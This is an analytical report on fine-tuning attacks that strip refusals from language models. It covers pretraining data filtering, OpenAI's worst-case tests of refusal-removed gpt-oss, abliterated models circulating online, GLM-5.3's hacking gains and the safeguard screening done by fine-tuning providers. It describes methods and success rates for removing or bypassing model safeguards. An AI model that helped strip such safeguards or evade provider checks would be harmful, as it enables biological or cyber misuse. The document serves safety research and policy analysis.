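Fine-tuning attacks are dangerous because refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in the model. A model that never learned how to make a pathogen cannot help an attacker make one, even after its refusals are removed. Models that lack this knowledge are the best evidence that fine-tuning attacks can be prevented, at least if "prevented" means that attackers don't get what they want.

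A developer can use two methods to try to leave a model without dangerous knowledge. Unlearning trains a finished model to lose its knowledge of a topic. Data filtering removes documents about the topic from the pretraining text. Filtering is the bigger commitment because a developer may discover a mistake only at the end of a long training run and have to start again.

### The *Deep Ignorance* experiment

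In *Deep Ignorance*, Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues, mostly from the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, trained several models from scratch to test filtering of the training data. Each has 6.9 billion weights and was trained on 550 billion tokens. The researchers wanted to exclude biology that overlaps with what someone would need to make biological weapons, such as techniques for modifying viruses.

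Their filter started with a list of technical terms, which a language model extracted from papers on these topics. A simple text search then kept the documents that contained fewer than two of the terms, about 92% of the pretraining documents. The "strong" filter deleted all the others. The "weak" filter did the same for most of the training, but in the final stage it passed them to a small classifier, which kept the harmless ones. The weak filter therefore removed about 5% of the documents in that stage, compared with 9% for the strong filter. Even running the classifier throughout would have added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

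The usual test of this knowledge is WMDP-Bio, a set of four-option multiple-choice questions that are harmless in themselves but cover related topics. A model can score 46% by always choosing the longest answer, so O'Brien and colleagues made two harder versions. The first drops every question that other models could answer from the options alone. In the second, the model rates each answer without seeing the others. Guessing scores 25% on both.

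| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biology, hard-to-guess questions | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Biology, answers rated separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

Filtering lowered one biology score to the level of guessing and left general ability almost unchanged. But the unfiltered model hadn't learned much biology either. The researchers could afford to train it only until it scored above 50% on the standard WMDP-Bio test, and they say it isn't competitive with other open models of its size. The experiment shows that filtering can stop a weak model from learning a modest amount of dangerous biology. A stronger model might infer some of the missing facts from the ordinary biology that remains.

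O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on text about the removed topics. The filtered models substantially resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models protected after pretraining. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles didn't raise their biology scores at all. RepNoise, by contrast, lost much of its effect after training on a hundred harmless examples.

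### Why unlearning is easier to undo

*Deep Ignorance* mainly compared filtering with circuit breaking, which trains a finished model so that harmful text produces scrambled internal activity. Before any attack, circuit breaking worked about as well as filtering. It did better on the multiple-choice questions and worse when the model rated each answer separately. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working after harmless fine-tuning.

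Casper and colleagues report that fine-tuning undoes unlearning within dozens of steps. This is probably because unlearning mostly blocks access to the knowledge rather than removing it, so a little training restores access. A model trained on filtered data has to learn the material for the first time.

Rosati and colleagues tested the strongly filtered model as part of their work on curvature. They counted the training steps each model needed to reach 60% on WMDP-Bio, stopping after about 510 steps. The table shows the two training speeds they used for the filtered model.

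| Model | Score before the attack | Steps needed, slower training | Steps needed, faster training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Deep Ignorance*, strong filter | 41% | Not reached after 510 | 126 |
| Llama-3.1-8B after unlearning or a similar defence (nine methods) | 20% to 34% | 23 to 70 | 20 to 66 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary version | 48% | 20 | 10 |

The nine altered Llama models started with lower scores than the filtered model, but all nine reached the target sooner. A low score on a knowledge test is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks the knowledge.

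The comparison with Llama isn't a fair measure of filtering, because Llama is a different and much more capable model that started seven points closer to the target. The 510-step figure is especially hard to interpret. Rosati and colleagues note that the unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* model hardly learns anything at speeds below the slower of these two, so the whole family may be slow to train at the slower speed, with or without a filter. The 126 steps at the faster speed are more informative, and far fewer than 10,000. Part of that difference may come from the test, since Rosati's group used WMDP-Bio itself, where a model can gain points by getting better at multiple choice.

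#### The retest with a proper control

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, a later paper from Rosati's group, compared the filtered model with its unfiltered counterpart, training each three times for 293 steps. The unfiltered model typically took 125 steps to get 60% of its training examples right, and the filtered one took 150. On questions held back from training, the unfiltered model got 60.0% right by the end and the filtered one 45.3%. Filtering seemed to help, mainly with questions the attacker hadn't supplied.

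The researchers then rescaled some of the weights, which changes how fast a model trains but not its answers. This takes one pass over those weights and needs no data. The rescaled filtered model reached the 60% mark in 125 steps, as fast as the unfiltered model, and scored 54.0% on the held-back questions. Rescaling the unfiltered model in the opposite direction slowed it to 225 steps and cut its score to 42.7%, below that of the original filtered model. The researchers conclude that filtering may offer little or no resistance to tampering once this effect is taken into account.

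That conclusion goes further than the results. The rescaled filtered model and the unfiltered one still differed by six points, although with three runs each this could be chance. The attack also used plain gradient descent, which rescaling affects directly, and other training methods may respond differently. And the test doesn't show where the extra correct answers came from. The filtered model might have learned facts from the attack data that also applied to other questions, or reasoned from general biology, either of which would help a criminal. Or it might have become better at the test's format, which wouldn't.

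The paper's discussion makes the more cautious claim that filtering can still be useful but doesn't guarantee slow recovery. This claim seems right, especially as the retest was far shorter than the original 10,000-step attacks.

### Larger models and finer filters

Two later studies use medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, because small models can learn enough of it for researchers to measure. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) removes individual medical words and phrases instead of whole documents. This does less damage to the model's knowledge of neighbouring subjects, because a mostly non-medical article can stay in the training data without its medical passages.

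The models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. At the largest size, an unfiltered model needed about one seven-thousandth of the computing power to predict medical text as well as a model trained with token filtering, and about one thirtieth to match one trained with document filtering. Both gaps grew with model size. Token filtering was also ten times more robust to fine-tuning than a leading unlearning method.

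*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) found the same trend in models with up to 5 billion weights. The effect on the removed topics grew with model size, while the effect on everything else stayed small. The paper also proposed a cheaper alternative to training a separate filtered model for each group of users. The method adds a small module to each layer for each sensitive topic. Text on a topic always updates that topic's modules, but only sometimes updates the shared weights. Deleting the modules then removes most of what the model learned about the topic.

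In tests on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, models without the relevant module resisted fine-tuning about as well as models trained on filtered data, and much better than models that had undergone unlearning. The attacks used only about half a million tokens, and Roland and colleagues expect more data to restore part of the ability. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* presents the method as a way to restrict risky knowledge while keeping it available to trusted users. For example, a developer could publish the weights without the virology module and offer the complete model only to vetted laboratories. AE Studio, which led the research, says no production models use the method yet.

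#### Filtering plus suppression

A developer can also train the model to be worse at predicting the removed documents. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) filtered out medical documents, then after every 50 steps of pretraining took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of them. It measured how much medical text an attacker needed to make the model predict such text as well as an unfiltered model does.

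Models with 1 billion weights resisted about 100,000 tokens of fine-tuning after filtering alone, and about 2.1 million after filtering with suppression. Adding suppression increased resistance 3 times in the smallest model and 20 times in the largest, while applying unlearning after filtering increased it by only about 50%. A drawback of suppression is that it made the models somewhat worse at biology, though the decline was far smaller than in medicine.

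Two million tokens is only about 0.01% of the model's pretraining data. The 100,000 tokens for filtering alone are about three thousand times fewer than the 305 million that the *Deep Ignorance* models withstood. The models, topics and measures differ, and a model can get better at predicting medical articles partly by picking up their style. Whichever measure is closer to real danger, the result is a reason not to assume that filtering generally withstands 305 million tokens of fine-tuning.

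*Deep Ignorance* reports that adding deliberately wrong documents about the removed topics to the training data gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone. Fine-tuning on such documents often raised the filtered models' scores. The researchers suspect that the documents made the models more familiar with biology in general, which helped them guess.

### What a determined attacker can still do

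An attacker can skip fine-tuning and put the missing information in the prompt. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues had the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers. The questions were meant to be hard for a layperson but easy with the right summary. The filtered models did well when given the summaries. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences stopped attacks that used both fine-tuning and supplied text.

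They reply that someone who can find the right document for the model could also read it themselves, so the model adds little. This is convincing when the answer sits in one paragraph, but less so when a model searches by itself and combines dozens of papers. Human experts search their own field better than outsiders do. The same may be true of models, so a filtered model might also be worse at finding what it needs. Casper and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, nobody had tested this in large models.

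#### The price of new training

An attacker can also teach the model what the filter removed. O'Brien and colleagues concede that running 10,000 training steps isn't much harder for an attacker who can already run 100. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one of the long attacks in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $50 in computing time.

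Maiwald and colleagues, several of them at the UK AI Security Institute, found that restoring removed knowledge cost a similar amount in protein language models, which predict the sequences of building blocks that make up proteins. They trained models with up to 3 billion weights and left out all viral proteins. This made the models worse at tasks involving viruses, especially the larger models, but barely affected their performance on everything else. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored almost all of the lost performance. The cost rose with model size, but was only $47 to $79 for the largest model.

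Advocates of filtering answer that the main obstacle for an attacker is getting the data. *Deep Ignorance* points out that producing the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000, and suggests that an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars and find expert help. The argument is reasonable, but the $200,000 figure is only a loose guide because it includes writing expert test questions, which an attacker doesn't need. The paper also says that nobody understands well how the effort put into such data affects what a model learns from it. Maiwald and colleagues assume in their estimates that the attacker already has suitable data. Filtering should work best where the dangerous material is hard to collect because it is rare, secret or scattered.

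#### Topics that are hard to separate

Filtering a topic out of the training data requires being able to recognise the documents about it. According to Casper and colleagues, filtering has worked for whole areas of science and engineering, but not for simple tendencies such as toxicity, nor for some very narrow scientific topics. They consider it an open question whether filtering can work for offensive hacking, because it overlaps so much with defending computers. A developer who removed everything useful for writing malware would also remove much of the data that makes a model good at programming.

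Roland's group removed cybersecurity texts and the programming language Lisp, which suggests that filtering isn't limited to biology. But the cybersecurity texts were research papers, and Lisp is rare enough that few other tasks depend on it. Neither result shows that a developer could remove a model's ability to attack software while keeping its ability to write software well.

Even in biology the separation is imperfect. When Glarou and Jaggi filtered medicine out of the training data for 1-billion-weight models, correct answers to biology questions also became less likely. The drop was about a third as large as the drop for medical questions, on their scale. Finer filters reduce this problem but probably won't remove it, because vaccine researchers and weapon makers need some of the same facts.

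### Which developers filter

Filtering is already common in some form. Rathi and Radford write that most leading AI companies use basic filtering as part of their safety work, and cite documents from OpenAI, Google and Meta. Maiwald and colleagues call filtering the preferred safeguard for biological models. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, left out a large set of viral proteins.

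Companies' filtering of training data for general-purpose models is much harder to judge. When *Deep Ignorance* appeared in August 2025, none of the developers that mentioned filtering had given precise details of what they removed, how much they removed, or how they checked the result. Casper and colleagues made a similar complaint in 2026. They also report that one version of filtering was ineffective in OpenAI's gpt-oss, so a company's statement that it filters its data is weak evidence that its model lacks dangerous knowledge.

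The public evidence also covers only small models. The larger gpt-oss model has about seventeen times as many weights as the largest filtered language model in these experiments. The trend up to 5 billion weights is encouraging, but larger models learn more from each example, so the few documents a filter misses may matter more. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models would need more extensive filtering.

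### Filtering does not protect refusals

The *Deep Ignorance* models had no refusal training, so the experiment couldn't show whether filtering makes refusals last longer. O'Brien and colleagues also attacked models that another group had trained on text filtered for toxic and harmful content, and these didn't consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered models. The researchers suggest that filtering can remove precise facts because they come from a small set of documents, whereas willingness to comply with harmful requests needs no special knowledge.

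A developer can still combine data filtering with refusal training. Rathi and Radford found that models trained on data with medical content filtered out learned to refuse medical questions better than unfiltered models did, though they had expected that a model might need to know about medicine to recognise the questions it should refuse. If someone then removed those refusals by fine-tuning, the model would answer medical questions, but mostly incorrectly.

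An attacker would gain as much as before on subjects that were not filtered out. Most of the eleven prohibited uses in the 2023 tests of OpenAI's service, such as fraud and political campaigning, require ordinary writing and general knowledge that no developer would filter out. Filtering is therefore evidence against the fourth reading of "cannot be prevented", that nobody can stop serious harm from following, but only for harms that depend on specialised knowledge. It is not evidence against the first reading, that testers can alter every model they try.

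Filtering would also make it easier for a fine-tuning provider to spot attempts to restore the dangerous knowledge. Ten examples were enough to remove most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals, but to restore a missing field of science, a customer would have to upload a large amount of text about it, which should be much harder to hide among ordinary training data.

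## OpenAI's gpt-oss: testing a model with its refusals removed

In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two language models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. It had trained both to refuse harmful requests but assumed that attackers would undo this training, so before the release it measured how dangerous attackers could make the larger model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the tests. Other developers had estimated the risks of their open-weight models from how often the released version refused unsafe requests, which reveals little about a version that no longer refuses.

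### The simulated attacker

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with skilled staff, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could train an existing model further but couldn't build one like gpt-oss from scratch. They played this role themselves, using OpenAI's system for training its reasoning models. The system uses reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to good results.

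OpenAI first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and it kept its ability on tests such as GPQA, a set of hard science questions. OpenAI then trained two versions to be as capable as possible, one in biology, with access to a web browser, and the other in hacking. Most attacks on refusals only unlock what a model can already do, but OpenAI also used this training to try to make the model more capable.

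OpenAI judged the results by its Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling risks of severe harm. Under the framework, a model has "High" capability in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat, beyond what they could get without it. OpenAI had placed its o3 model below that level but had treated ChatGPT Agent, released in July 2025, as High. In cybersecurity, it considered all existing models well below the High threshold.

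### Results in biology

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives scores for human experts on the same tests. The 80th percentile is the score that only a fifth of the experts beat.

| Test | Skill | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long-form questions | Knowledge of each stage of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above the experts |
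| Tacit knowledge | Practical know-how that is hard to find in writing | 63% (80th percentile), 80% (experts' most common answers) | Between the two |
| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | 42% (median) | Below |
| TroubleshootingBench | Finding errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% (80th percentile) | Below |

The fine-tuned model was good at answering written questions and much weaker at working out why an experiment had failed. The released version scored zero on the long-form questions because it refused them, so testing only that version would have missed the model's strongest area.

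Wallace and colleagues compared the fine-tuned model with a version of o3 that doesn't refuse. The fine-tuned model scored one point higher on the tacit knowledge test and lower on the other three. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran four more tests, on which the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 on average. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the evidence and concluded that gpt-oss-120b had not reached High.

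The threshold concerns novices, but the tests compare the model with experts, which weakens this conclusion. A model that troubleshoots worse than the median specialist could still greatly help a novice. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that most of their tests are harmless stand-ins for important steps in an attack. Such tests can show that a model lacks a skill, but they can't measure how much further a novice would get with the model's help.

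### Results in hacking

The first hacking tests were capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find a hidden piece of text. OpenAI trained the hacking version on easier challenges and kept the professional-level ones for the final test. Given twelve tries at each challenge, this version scored three percentage points below o3, and its improvement over the original gpt-oss was within the margin of error.

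The harder tests used five simulated computer networks, where a model had to combine several steps into a complete attack. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any of them unaided.

Wallace and colleagues traced most failures to general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands and giving up on good ideas too soon. The original model never refused these tasks, so removing refusals didn't help. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. An attacker searching public source code for flaws could perhaps make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably couldn't.

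### The argument for release

These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights. The reasoning comes down to three premises:

1. Determined attackers will be able to remove the model's refusals.
2. A developer should therefore judge the model by the worst that an altered version could do.
3. An altered gpt-oss stays below High and adds little to what people can already download.

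The evidence for the first premise is very strong. Refusals can still stop people who don't look for an altered copy, but they can't support a claim that a model is safe regardless of who uses it.

For the third, OpenAI compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, three Chinese open-weight models. On most of the biology tests, at least one of these models, without extra training, came close to the fine-tuned gpt-oss. The exception was TroubleshootingBench, where gpt-oss did significantly better than all three even before it was fine-tuned. This matters because practical troubleshooting is probably where a novice most needs help.

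OpenAI didn't fine-tune the other three models, and it gave only gpt-oss a browser. Both choices probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to the others than it was. If so, gpt-oss added even less danger than the tests suggest.

### Was the fine-tuning strong enough?

Few attackers could have matched OpenAI's effort. Training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 processors, or about $4 million at an assumed $2 an hour. An attacker with a million dollars or more could therefore spend a sizeable fraction of the original training cost on further training. Wallace and colleagues also tried other ways to improve the hacking version, including training it on a stronger model's successful attempts and letting it choose the best of several possible next actions, but none added more than four percentage points.

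OpenAI asked SecureBio, the AI evaluation organisation METR and the researcher Daniel Kang to review the method. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they had marked as most urgent. After the review, OpenAI added training on debugging laboratory procedures and created TroubleshootingBench, a benchmark whose procedures a model can't find online. It declined to use better supporting software in every test because it expected little improvement.

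Still, the tests give only a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve. Wallace and colleagues say their training data was fairly small and that they didn't try to restore the hazardous material OpenAI had filtered out of the pretraining data. They also used simple tools, although earlier research had found that a model can hack better when software divides the task among several copies of it.

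A later model shows how much capability further training can add. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai introduced GLM-5.3, which uses the same base model as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and all the improvement came from training after pretraining. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, reports that scores more than doubled on tests of exploitation, which means turning a software flaw into a working attack. It adds that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected".

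Z.ai is an AI company, not a criminal group, and gpt-oss may have had less room for improvement because OpenAI had already trained it extensively in this way. But the example makes it harder to assume that a few months of testing will find everything a set of weights can be trained to do. An attacker can also return to old weights years later with better methods. Casper and colleagues report that people were downloading gpt-oss-120b more than three million times a month, and OpenAI can't recall those copies.

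### Small additions accumulate

OpenAI's comparison group changed during testing. At first it was mainly DeepSeek R1, which SecureBio found the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally outperformed. OpenAI then found that the newly released Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 were competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss. This strengthened the case for releasing gpt-oss, although the model itself had not become any safer.

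The same thing can happen with every release. Suppose developers may publish any model that scores at most 3 points higher than the best open model on a test of dangerous ability. Ten releases could then raise the best score by up to 30 points, and each developer could truthfully say that its own model added little.

Wallace and colleagues warn of this danger and say that developers should consider a model's total risk as well as the risk it adds. OpenAI considered both, because it also required gpt-oss to stay below High. That limit is the part of OpenAI's argument that can stop risk from accumulating, but it restrains only developers who adopt a similar limit and test an altered version of their model against it. In their 2026 review, Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight release with reported tests of this kind.

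Governments have since run their own tests. In July 2026 Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of Kimi, launched Kimi K3 and planned to publish its weights within eleven days. Before it did, the British and American AI testing institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, jointly assessed the model's hacking ability. Such a test can warn defenders, but the institutes have no obvious way to stop a Chinese company from publishing the weights.

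### How far open models trail closed ones

If closed models reach a dangerous level first, the gap between closed and open models determines how long the world has to prepare. The same two institutes estimated it in 2026:

- CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, released in June, roughly matched the overall ability of an OpenAI model from December 2025, a gap of six months. In hacking, it matched an Anthropic model from February, a gap of four months.
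- UK AISI estimated that GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind in hacking. For open models released between January and September 2025, it had measured a gap of six to ten months.

UK AISI's two figures suggest the gap was narrowing, at least in hacking. Even the longest of the estimates for 2026 is short compared with the time hospitals or small firms often take to replace old software.

These figures also suggest that OpenAI's threshold in biology no longer separates open models from closed ones. OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent as High in July 2025. By June 2026, people could download a model about as capable overall as one OpenAI released five months after ChatGPT Agent. This is an inference, because overall ability is not the same as skill in biology. But developers could no longer assume that a leading open-weight model would stay below High once its refusals were removed.

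### GLM-5.3 and the end of the safe margin

The evidence on hacking is more direct. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026 and offered it only to selected defenders, because it could build complete, sophisticated software attacks by itself. GLM-5.3 followed a few months later. Blanco's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that in an Anthropic test, the model produced working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview. In separate tests by the security firm Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026). In 2025, gpt-oss had completed none of the simulated attacks in OpenAI's tests, though those were different tasks.

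Z.ai recognised the danger. It delayed publishing the weights for two weeks, gave selected security partners early access, and used the time to test and strengthen the model's safeguards (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). It then released the weights under a licence that allows almost any use (*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*).

The delay gave some defenders a short head start. But stronger safeguards do little against the attacker OpenAI had imagined, and Z.ai's weren't strong anyway. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques bypassed them between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The researchers work for Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the result because it competes with Z.ai and doesn't publish its models' weights. But they cite a separate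 assessment by CAISI, a US government body, that also ranked GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model at hacking.

According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai defended release differently, arguing that advanced tools for defence should also be available to small security teams and developers of free software, not only to the customers of a few closed companies. This is a serious point, because defenders can use the same skill to find and repair flaws. Fasano and colleagues also accept that defenders can benefit. Whether attackers or defenders gain more probably depends on how quickly people install fixes, which no test of the model can measure.

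With a model like GLM-5.3 available, the two parts of OpenAI's third premise can conflict. A company that published an equally capable model would add little to what people can already download, but it could no longer argue that the altered model falls well short of dangerous ability. A rule based only on added risk would allow the release even if a fixed capability threshold forbade it.

Wallace and colleagues wrote that even small open models might reach High if progress continued, and that safe releases would then need new methods, such as ways to stop users from training a model for certain tasks. TAR, one of their examples, had already failed several outside tests. They also recommended making society more resilient to biological and digital attacks, which doesn't depend on protecting a model's weights.

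### Altered models in circulation

People who want a model without refusals can usually download one instead of making it. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that in July 2026 Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, hosted more than 6,500 models tagged as having had their safeguards removed. One popular tag, "abliterated", refers to weakening the internal activity linked to refusal. This is the attack that got past SEAM without any training.

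The number is a better measure of how many altered models are available than of how dangerous they are. Many of the 6,500 are probably small models, or copies of the same model in different formats, and a tag doesn't prove that the alteration worked. But the list also includes versions of some of the most capable open models. The creator of one altered version of GLM-5.3 claims that it refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests. Another version's creators advertise it for offensive hacking and claim to have tested it by generating working ransomware.

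Businesses have entered this market too. On 31 August 2026, less than three weeks after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, a start-up launched a version of the model with the refusals removed. According to 商傳媒's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026), a news report in Chinese, the company offers it for work such as security testing and says it retains the original model's reasoning and programming abilities.

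Some users, such as security testers who need to write attacks, have good reasons to want such a model. The developer of Heretic, a tool for removing refusals, told Stokel-Walker that the result is simply "an answering machine". Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, thinks determined criminals could alter a model themselves, but is more worried about finished copies being offered to everyone. That concern is convincing for people with little technical skill, who gain most from a finished copy. In October, Hugging Face took down one GLM-5.3 version marketed for attacks but left others online.

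### Evidence of actual misuse

The clearest evidence of harm comes from image generators. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. This crime requires no rare materials or scientific training, and the model's output is itself the harm. This supports the fourth reading of "cannot be prevented", that nobody can stop serious harm from following, though it shows only that nobody has stopped it so far.

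For language models, there is much less public evidence of harm. Casper and colleagues cite research that found open-weight models fine-tuned specifically for malicious tasks. This shows that people want such models, but not what damage the models have done. Blanco describes an October 2026 post by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who found no serious attacks publicly attributed to GLM-5.3 more than a month after its release. Lambert sees this as a reason to doubt calls to ban open models.

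The absence of known attacks counts against predictions of immediate disaster, but it is weak evidence about the longer term, because a month is a short time for someone to plan and carry out an attack and for investigators to trace its cause. Investigators may also never learn which model an attacker used, because someone who runs GLM-5.3 on their own computers leaves no record of their requests with Z.ai or Hugging Face.

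## OpenAI's fine-tuning service and the checks a provider can run

Unlike the developer of an open-weight model, a company that sells fine-tuning on its own machines has access to the customer's account, the training data, the finished model and every request the customer sends. OpenAI ran one of the best-known services of this kind for more than three years, added checks over that time, and is now closing it.

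### The service from 2023 to 2027

OpenAI opened fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 Turbo in August 2023. A year later it opened fine-tuning of GPT-4o to any developer on a paid plan, at $25 per million training tokens. According to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning now available for GPT-4o* (2024), a few dozen examples could be enough for good results. The company also said it continuously ran automated safety tests on fine-tuned models and monitored how customers used them. It later offered reinforcement fine-tuning, in which the customer supplies a program that scores the model's attempts. According to OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* guide, this method is available for only one reasoning model, o4-mini.

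The closure is happening in stages:

| Date | Change |
| --- | --- |
| 7 May 2026 | Organisations that have never fine-tuned a model can no longer start |
| 2 July 2026 | Organisations that haven't used a fine-tuned model in the past 60 days can't start new jobs |
| 23 October 2026 | Fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 nano shut down |
| 6 January 2027 | Nobody can start a new job |
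| 14 January 2027 | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini shut down, along with their fine-tuned versions |

OpenAI announced the last of these dates on 14 October 2026. Its August shutdown lists had not included GPT-4.1 or GPT-4.1 mini. A customer who trains a model on the last permitted day will have about a week to use it, unless OpenAI agrees to keep it running on dedicated machines.

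OpenAI attributed its decision to shut down self-serve fine-tuning to demand and cost, not safety. In an email to developers, quoted in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026), it wrote that newer models such as GPT-5.5 are much better at following instructions and formats, that prompting is now cheaper and faster, and that "we're seeing fewer use cases that require fine-tuning". One customer on OpenAI's developer forum, in the thread *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, guessed that the company wanted to save money.

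The change in May made attacks harder by limiting them to accounts that had already run a fine-tuning job. Before then, any paying customer could try one.

### Who still sells fine-tuning

In May 2026, Sawers wrote that business customers could still fine-tune Gemini through Google's Vertex AI and Claude through Amazon Bedrock, though AWS's changes in March had already made the Claude option doubtful. Microsoft still fine-tunes four GPT models for existing customers.

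Other companies offer fine-tuning of open-weight models. Together AI's *Together Post-Training* lets customers fine-tune Qwen, GLM and Kimi, and Thinking Machines Lab launched a service called Tinker in 2025. Anyone can download these weights, but the largest open models need hardware that few people own, so a careful service might still stop some attackers who lack the skill to set up fine-tuning themselves.

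OpenAI and Microsoft have both published descriptions of their checks. The table draws on OpenAI's 2024 announcement and its *Supervised fine-tuning* guide, and on the 2025 version of Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*.

| | OpenAI | Microsoft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | Screens the training data | Stops the job if the data contains harmful content above a set severity |
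| After training | Tests the model in 13 categories of harm, each with its own pass mark | Holds simulated conversations with the model, covering four categories of harm |
| If the model fails | Blocks it and names the failed categories | Does the same, and doesn't charge for the training |
| While customers use the model | Repeats safety tests and monitors use | Filters content, with settings that approved customers can change |

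Amazon and Google are harder to compare with these two. In the 2025 tests Bedrock screened training data and Vertex AI didn't.

### Knowing the customer

A provider can ask who a customer is and what the model is for, whether or not the law requires it, and can also check the account's history. OpenAI's closing rules work as a crude check on history, because they favour organisations with a record of ordinary use. The company also seems to give different customers access to different hacking models, since it recommends "the most capable cyber model available to you" in its notice retiring one of them.

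Some services may have few enough customers for staff to check each one. In the February 2026 blog post about Microsoft's service, davevoutila wrote that hundreds of customers had used fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. A company of Microsoft's size could speak to a few hundred organisations.

Identity checks won't reveal a stolen account or a dishonest employee at a respectable firm, and they don't prevent accidental damage. The studies discussed below measure only technical checks, so it is hard to say how many attackers identity checks would deter.

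### Screening the training data

Screening the training data lets a provider stop an attack before it changes the model. It works best against careless attackers, since a filter that judges each example on its own cannot catch every attack. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) assembled eight published attacks in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, and basic content moderation caught none.

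Filters also block honest customers. *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI* (Ayala, 2025), a question on Microsoft's support site, describes a fine-tuning job that failed because the filter had marked 70 lines of the training data as violent. Ayala's organisation was building a classifier and said it needed those lines. A model that has to recognise threats needs examples of them in its training data. Microsoft had already approved the organisation to change the filters on its finished models, but customers cannot change the thresholds for the fine-tuning checks.

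When a job fails, Microsoft names the type of harm, and in Ayala's case the message also pointed to particular lines. This feedback helps someone with a legitimate dataset, but an attacker gets it too, and failed jobs are free. A provider could count the failed jobs on each account and ask questions after the first few. Microsoft keeps only the verdicts from its evaluations, not the training data, but the verdicts would be enough for this.

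A filter has less text to check in reinforcement fine-tuning, because what the model learns depends more on the customer's scoring program than on written answers. A provider that offers reinforcement fine-tuning therefore has to assess the scoring program too.

### Changing the training

A provider can also let a suspicious job run but make it less harmful. The TamperBench experiments suggest combining a cap on training steps with a starting model built to resist light attacks. The provider can also mix refusals into the customer's data, which helped in the 2023 tests of GPT-3.5 Turbo.

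Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, found that mixing in refusals works much less well as the harmful share of the data grows. Their own method intervenes at every training step. The provider keeps a small set of harmful requests paired with refusals, 100 in the experiments, and calculates two gradients. Write u for the gradient on the customer's examples and s for the gradient on the refusals. If the two point in broadly opposite directions, learning from the customer's data would weaken the refusals. SafeGrad then removes the part of u that opposes s:

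u′ = u − (u · s / |s|²) × s

Suppose s = (1, 0) and u = (−2, 3). The formula gives u′ = (0, 3), so the model still learns in the second direction but no longer unlearns its refusals in the first. The provider then trains on the sum of u′ and s. If the gradients don't conflict, the provider leaves u unchanged.

The team tested this on Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, which they trained to judge whether a text is positive or negative.

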